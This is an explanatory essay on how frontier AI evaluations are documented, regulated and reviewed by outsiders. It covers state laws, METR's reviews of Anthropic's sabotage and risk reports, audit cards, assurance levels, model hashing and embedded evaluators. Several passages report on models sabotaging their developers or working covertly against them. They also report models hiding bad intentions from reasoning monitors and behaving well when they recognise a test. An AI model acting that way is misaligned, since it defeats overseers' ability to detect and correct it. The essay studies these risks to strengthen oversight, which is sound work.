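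The FDA has no authority over the water-utility test, but its criterion is easy to apply there. An attack on a water supply could kill people, so the record should include tests of the evaluation's components, most obviously the grader. The employee reviewed only the 14 runs that the grader had marked as successes. If the grader detects only half of all real successes, the six confirmed ones imply about 12 in total, or 3% of the 400 runs. Nobody can rule this out from the record. The developer could have checked by having a person read a random sample of the other 386 runs.

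Under the FDA's test, companies must judge the harm a failure could do before taking their own safeguards into account. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its monitoring system makes a failure harmless and that brief documentation is therefore enough. The regulator would then have too little information to judge whether the monitoring works. The EU's proportionality rule is more exposed to this problem because it relies on the developer's own estimate of the risk. An outsider can more easily assess what a failure could do, as the FDA's test requires.

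Two levels are rather coarse, however. Almost every frontier model could contribute to someone's death in some way, so applying the criterion to whole models would put nearly all of them in the higher group. Applying it to each risk separately would be more useful. The developer would then submit full component tests for cyberattacks, for example, and a summary for the model's tendency to invent book titles.

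### Publishing a summary: California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly governs what developers publish. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

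These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It covers ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, security and the risks of using models inside the company. For each new model, they must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic information such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It also summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card or model card that includes this information counts as the report.

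Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. New York's amended Act has the same provisions.

A reader who finds a blacked-out passage therefore knows that something is missing and has some idea why. For example, the developer might write that it removed two paragraphs about weaknesses in a named brand of water pump because attackers could exploit them. An auditor could later ask for those paragraphs and check them against the description.

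The rule is much weaker for information that was never in the published document. SB 53 requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The developer in the example could write, "The model's success rate in our test of attacks on infrastructure was below our threshold." That is true, but it omits the 1.5%, the 400 runs, the grader's original count of 14 and the missing defenders. On the wording of the law, the developer has redacted nothing, so under this provision it doesn't have to explain the omissions or keep the record, as it would if it had published the full report with one line blacked out.

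The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection. It would probably cover a claim that the model "cannot attack infrastructure", which six successes contradict. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer could defend its sentence about the threshold on that basis. New York's 2025 text also prohibited knowing and materially misleading "omissions" in developers' safety documents. The amended version doesn't use that word, although a court might still find that a true sentence misleads because of what it leaves out.

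The time limits also differ. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in January 2034. New York's 2025 text would have required the developer to keep the test records until 2039, whereas the current rule requires it to keep only redacted information, for five years. SB 53 doesn't state when the five years begin, but if they begin at publication, they end in January 2032, while customers are still using the model.

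Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

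A few sentences are enough for a first alert. But all three states allow developers to amend the report when they learn more without requiring them to, whereas the EU's Code expects regular updates and a final report. California officials may therefore have to ask a developer for the cause of an incident, even after the developer has worked it out. The public will learn less than officials, because the state's annual reports on incidents, due from January 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated.

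### Where the tests disagree

The water-utility record passes the tests at either end of the table and fails the three in between.

| Test | Result for the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties could replicate the procedure | Pass | Nothing |
| An experienced auditor with no connection to the work could understand it | Fail | Reasons for the eight rejections, and the reviewer's name and date |
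| Someone unfamiliar with the test could understand its limits | Fail | A statement that nobody was defending the networks |
| The detail matches a possible risk of death | Fail | A test of the grader |
| The developer publishes a summary and explains any redactions | Pass, with one sentence | Nothing |

Suppose instead that the developer had recorded every reason and assumption and tested the grader, but had deleted the model version after releasing an improved one. An experienced auditor could follow the whole file and might find the conclusion convincing, but nobody could rerun the test. The same would be true if the developer had not recorded a setting that limited how long the model could work on each attack.

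A reader may therefore be able to repeat a test without understanding it, or understand it without being able to repeat it, so a regulator who needs both should ask for both. A successful repeat is stronger evidence that the result is real than an understanding of the method is. But if the original test used a bad grader, an exact repeat will reproduce the mistake, and someone has to understand the method to notice it.

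Publishing enough detail for a third party to replicate the results would also expose logs of successful attacks and other material that the public shouldn't have. A developer can keep the complete record for replication and publish a summary, but SB 53 requires only the summary.

To pass every test, the example would need the reasons for the eight rejections, the reviewer's details and the note about defenders, which would all fit on a page. It would also need a test of the grader, which might take a few days of reading logs, but that is a small effort when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone attack a water supply.

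### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has come closest to giving someone the right to read such a record. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of SB 53 and adds an annual independent audit for large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

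The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The audit team needs people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, which partly defines an "experienced auditor" for AI. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result.

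The Act requires the auditor's report to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the audit method and the nature of the information reviewed. Readers can therefore tell whether the auditor examined test logs or only interviewed managers.

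The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. On request, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get access "with redactions". These redactions are surprising in a law meant to help the state supervise developers, because they can cover trade secrets. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports.

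The Act may also make it difficult for auditors to document their own work. Audits must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the United States normally means the standards for auditing financial statements. Those standards call for a file that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could follow. But SB 315 allows the developer to insist that auditors work on its premises, and to restrict them from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing material. An auditor who read the eight rejected successes but could not take notes would struggle to produce such a file. The two sides could agree to keep the auditor's file in a locked room at the developer's office, provided that the developer could not alter it and a later reviewer could have access to it.

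Another provision requires developers to supply the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will help officials use software to compare many models. But the format won't add detail, so software will be no better than a person at verifying the statement "below our threshold".

California regulates AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Audit reports must cover the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, and remedies. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents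 for at least ten years, three years longer than the PCAOB requires for financial audits. SB 813 adds a voluntary class of state-approved verification organisations. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

A developer might still volunteer for an audit because, under one of the new laws, an audit can help reduce its liability for harm. The developers most willing to volunteer are likely to be those that expect a good result, as with sellers who voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell.

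### How detailed a safety framework should be

An auditor checking compliance in Illinois has to compare what the developer did with what it promised in its framework. If the framework is vague, the auditor has little to check against, however much evidence they can see. For example, if the water-utility developer promised only to "assess cyber risks before release", running a test was enough to comply. Missing reasons, an untested grader and a narrow pass would not count as deviations.

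California has to decide how specific these frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The others include which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. The report, published on 10 November, is meant to guide officials who implement SB 53 and similar laws.

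Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Under the approach that gives their report its title, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then use it to check the companies' claims, and legislators can use it to write better rules later.

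On this reasoning, a framework should at least be specific enough to check. The introduced version of the RAISE Act had a good test for this: a third party had to be able to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its own rules. A developer could pass by defining success in the water-utility test and promising to run the test at least 400 times on the final version, without safeguards, and to add safeguards if the model succeeds in 3% of runs or more. Without the definition, an auditor couldn't tell whether to use the grader's count of 14, by which the developer broke its promise, or the reviewer's count of six, by which it didn't.

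Current laws give developers a reason to avoid specific promises. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that promises 400 test runs and completes 380 has broken its framework, while a competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and completed 20 probably has not. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, but California and Illinois require it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's stronger wording may help if the new office is willing to reject vague frameworks.

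Developers who worry that tests go out of date quickly can already change their framework at any time under SB 53, if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They can also reasonably object that publishing tests may help attackers, but that objection hardly applies to the number of runs, the threshold or the definition of success.

The more serious criticism of SB 53 is that it relies heavily on trust, with little verification. It requires no outside audit. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to demand the test records behind them. Officials may learn of a problem from an employee, whom the law protects, or the attorney general may obtain records in an investigation. Both routes are more likely to reveal a problem that someone already suspects than to catch an ordinary mistake in a grader.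 Singer and colleagues defend the law as a critical first step but agree that California will need stronger ways to evaluate models.

Two of the writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome, Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic. Their argument may still be right, and the gap they acknowledge is visible in the text of the law.

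In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the emphasis on disclosure, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, since officials might learn little about a model released in 2027 from a test chosen in 2025. It is less persuasive against requiring companies to state their own promises in a form that others can check. A rule requiring a number, a definition of success and a minimum number of runs for every threshold would still let the developer choose the test.

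Newsom's advisers want the state to go further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. A common minimum would make a vague framework less advantageous, because a company could no longer avoid a standard by leaving it out of its own promises.

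These are only recommendations so far. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require independent audits or evaluations before release, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies summarised in late November. If California adopts mandatory testing, it will have to decide whether testers start from the developer's records or run their own tests. Starting from the records would be cheaper, but only if developers had kept more than SB 53 now requires.

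## What outside reviewers need beyond the document

A reviewer who has only a document can check whether it is complete and consistent. With the X-ray company's technical file, the reviewer can go through the EU's list of required contents and see that the file includes accuracy by group. The reviewer can also check whether the results for the two groups give the 94% average.

Neither check would reveal that the company had collected 1,100 X-rays from group B and dropped 100 that the model got wrong. The model would have been right in 760 of 1,100 cases (69%) instead of the reported 760 of 1,000 (76%), but the figures in the file would still be consistent. The reviewer could discover this only from the company's list of all the X-rays it collected, or from an employee willing to mention the missing ones. The reviewer would also need access to the installed system to find out whether hospitals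 run the version the company tested.

### Automated reading for compliance

Software can now do much of the checking for completeness. *PASTA* presents a tool for small teams that must comply with several policies but have no legal staff. The user fills in a detailed model card. The tool divides each policy into short passages, skips those irrelevant to the system, and uses a language model to compare the rest with the card. It rates how relevant each passage is and how far the system seems to violate it, then shows the results as a coloured grid with recommendations.

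The tool takes under two minutes and about $3 to check a card against five policies: the EU's AI Act and privacy law, two American state laws and a Canadian bill. Three of the five total more than 74,000 words, which would take a person about five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The tool's developers compared its ratings with those of human experts using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for relevance, and between 87% and 94% of the tool's ratings fell within one point of the experts'. That is good enough to direct a reader to passages worth checking, but not to decide whether a company has broken the law, especially as the agreement was weaker on violations and one point could separate a pass from a fail.

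Twelve practitioners also tried the tool. They took 28 minutes on average to fill in the card and less than seven to find the risks in the results. They felt confident about what they found, but that doesn't mean they were right.

The tool uses only the card to assess a system. If the X-ray company typed 96% for group B instead of 76%, the tool couldn't detect the wrong figure and would probably give better ratings on accuracy. A developer could also run the tool on its own card and reword the card until the warnings disappeared, without changing the system.

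An inexpensive reading of the files is still useful to a regulator. An official with 500 files could have them all read for about $1,500, identify those that omit a required subject, and use the time saved to check facts. Reading the underlying logs also costs money, so it helps to know which files warrant it.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published unusually full accounts of what it needed to check a developer's claims. The first concerned *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic wrote in summer 2025. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models was very low, though not quite negligible. Anthropic published it as practice for possible future duties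 under its own safety policy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its teams, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the test results were misleading. Anthropic completed it, but METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects.

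| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| Whether the systems that monitor the model are accurate | Further evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model | Further evidence |
| How much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models | Its methods and estimates, which METR could not verify directly |
| Whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | A correction to its earlier answer |
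| Whether any employee had raised a formal complaint related to the report | A statement that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

The correction is the best argument for this kind of review. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone reading only the draft would have had little chance of finding the mistake, since Anthropic found it only by investigating further.

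Other parts of the report also changed. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. One significant issue that remained was a lack of detail, because Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. That difficulty depends on precautions that only the company knows.

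METR could not check the answers to its checklist as thoroughly as it wanted. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because if one in five of the relevant employees knew of a problem, interviewing one at random would miss it 80% of the time. Interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

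METR agreed that the risk was very low. It was less sure of two of the three main claims behind that conclusion, partly because it thought a model might hide simple bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing.

### Reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its assessment. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

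Some of the answers concerned faults in Anthropic's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's automated scan for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks. Anthropic's staff then checked by hand that the unscanned tasks did not look more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one.

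The second admission made METR slightly less worried about secret side tasks but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. A reader who sees only final scores has no such sign of how carefully a developer runs its tests.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its tests, but METR recorded its own view of this claim as "Uncertain". The model might behave well because it recognised that a scenario was artificial, and METR knew of some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

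Evidence from outside the document was even more important in METR's next review. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy introduced regular Risk Reports, and METR reviewed the section of the first report on the danger that a model could automate scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven employees chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered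 the question. METR learned this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully judge whether employees had felt pressure to change their answers.

The wording of the options matters more than the missing answer. Even if all 16 employees had chosen "unlikely", each could have meant 1% or 49%, which is too imprecise to establish a "very low" risk. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation.

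Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. The report has 186 pages and discloses an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a personal blog. Anyone at Anthropic who said during those months that the safeguard was working would have been sincerely mistaken. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. He thought it should at least request one next time.

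Anthropic had some control over what METR published. In 2025 it reviewed METR's text for confidential information and changed nothing. In the 2026 reviews it also had a general right to veto publication, though METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review was never published. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate pilot covering several companies, none of which could veto the public report, but METR cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

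Incident investigators need still more. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026 depended on internal records that no model card or system card contains.

### Audit Cards

A reviewer's report also leaves things out, so readers need to know how much the reviewer could see. A finding of no problems is weaker evidence after three days with a model than after three months with its training records. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that reviewers report six features of their own work, in a separate card or a section of an existing report. They based the list on 25 earlier publications and refined it in interviews with experts.

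METR's 2025 review, which METR did not write as an audit card, covers most of the features.

| Feature | What the reviewer reports | METR's 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The reviewers' expertise and background | The organisation, but no individual reviewers |
| What | The goal and scope of the review, and when its findings expire | Anthropic's claims about Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and similar future models |
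| How | The method and how to interpret the results | Three defined ratings, applied to each main claim |
| Access | What the reviewers could see, and their time and resources | The documents, questions, dates and single interview |
| Integrity | How someone chose and paid the reviewers | The confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's check before publication, but nothing on payment |
| Review | Any independent check of the work, and how to correct it | A summary and definitions, but no outside check of METR's work |

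Staufer and colleagues also want reviewers to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. For example, METR had to assume that the computing estimates it received were right, and a reader who knows this can discount the conclusions that depend on those estimates.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations. They gave each feature two points for comprehensive information, one for minimal and zero for none. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for how it worked, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information on the evaluators' access, and none covered it comprehensively. Seventeen gave no information on integrity, including all seven by outside organisations, whose independence readers would most want to judge.

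These scores measure only what the reports disclose. An evaluator that explained why nobody had checked its work could get full marks for that feature, while one with excellent procedures would get none if its report left them out. Staufer and colleagues also chose the reports themselves and scored them against their own format. But the gap between the method and integrity scores is too large for a few disputed scores to explain, and evaluators could close it by adding one paragraph to each report.

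### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorter way to tell readers how far to trust an audit. The levels depend on how much auditors can check for themselves.

| Level | What auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them, with some non-public information | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
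| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The same range, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive them | That there has been no significant deception | Not yet feasible |

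The non-public information includes the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors need more of it as the level rises and as the audit covers more subjects. An auditor confirming one test result needs the logs and the model, while one assessing the whole company also needs to know what staff do with unreleased models.

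METR's 2025 review seems closest to AAL-1. It drew on confidential documents from Anthropic, but METR had no sure way to tell whether any were forged or whether Anthropic had left out important ones. More interviews and direct access to training records would have brought the review closer to AAL-2. Even then, a determined company might have deceived METR, since only AAL-4 would rule that out.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. METR similarly noted that its conclusion about research automation applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

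Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and Brundage runs one, AVERI, which launched the month the paper appeared. They would benefit if more companies had to hire auditors. The levels are still useful, because they discourage a company from advertising a brief check of one model as an audit of its safety.

### Reasons to withhold, and ways to share

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything a reviewer needs. A competitor could copy a training method, a thief could use a description of the company's security, and someone planning an attack could learn from the details of a safeguard. METR judged that the redactions in the 2025 report were fair, and that all five in the 2026 sabotage report withheld information whose release would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public. It found the label on one redaction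 incomplete, because the passage was withheld for public safety but also concerned the company's operational security.

A reviewer who compares the full document with the public version can tell the public whether the missing passages matter, which an outside reader cannot judge. In the 2025 report, METR found that only details about the differences between models were material to its assessment, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared on that subject.

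The hardest cases are facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. For example, how a developer trains a model to reason is a trade secret, but it also affects whether monitors can trust the model's reasoning. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this overlap has led to arguments and redactions, according to a person familiar with past dealings. AI companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

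A confidential channel solves part of the problem. EU rules already require an unredacted Model Report for the AI Office, and auditors in Illinois will have a right to unredacted documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then depend on the summary and would need to test that system on material with known contents.

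Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them could train a model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential tests that address this, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations.

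### Proof that the tested and released systems are the same

An evaluation is of limited use to a customer if the developer later changes the model without saying so. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that a model may change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes a way to prove that the tested and released systems are identical without publishing the model.

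The proposal uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. The developer would take three steps.

1. It publishes the hash of each version as part of the model's name, and runs the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
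2. It runs the tests for the system card in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify what ran there. This produces a permanent record of the complete transcripts and of the inputs' hashes.
3. It deposits a copy of the released system with a third party, who reveals it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are stronger on every risk in question. Anyone can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

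Before that date, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. This way, the developer could show that the model with the published hash produced a particular output while keeping the model secret.

Comparing the hashes would settle one subclaim in the triage company's safety case, that the clinics will run the version the company tested, because matching hashes mean the model is the same. If the hashes differ, the model has changed, and someone still has to investigate whether the change was a corrected typing error or a new round of training.

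The hash must also cover the rest of the product, such as the router, the filters and the standing instructions. But the hash of a frequently updated product might then change every day.

The proposal also doesn't ensure that a test was any good, or that the developer didn't run it ten times and publish the best result. The protected environment would need to keep a record of every run, including abandoned ones. Tang's post doesn't report a trial of the complete scheme, so the scheme's cost for a large commercial model is uncertain.

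### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and releases models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

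OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They get access to far more than any published document offers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each organisation gets only what its own assessment needs.

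| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
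| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise, and a longer one may follow in early 2027.

These pilots are deep but narrow in scope, and they fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and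 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on conversation matter because reviewers can request only records they know about or suspect exist. METR discovered the problem with Anthropic's training in 2025 because it knew to ask about pressure on the model's reasoning. A reviewer who reads ordinary messages between engineers might learn of a problem that no checklist covers. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but reviewers clearly lack access to Slack. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which a compliance auditor would most want to know.

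Anthropic had not settled its terms by October. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. But a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

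OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has more detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

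Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI extends the programme, those lists would help show what access to add.
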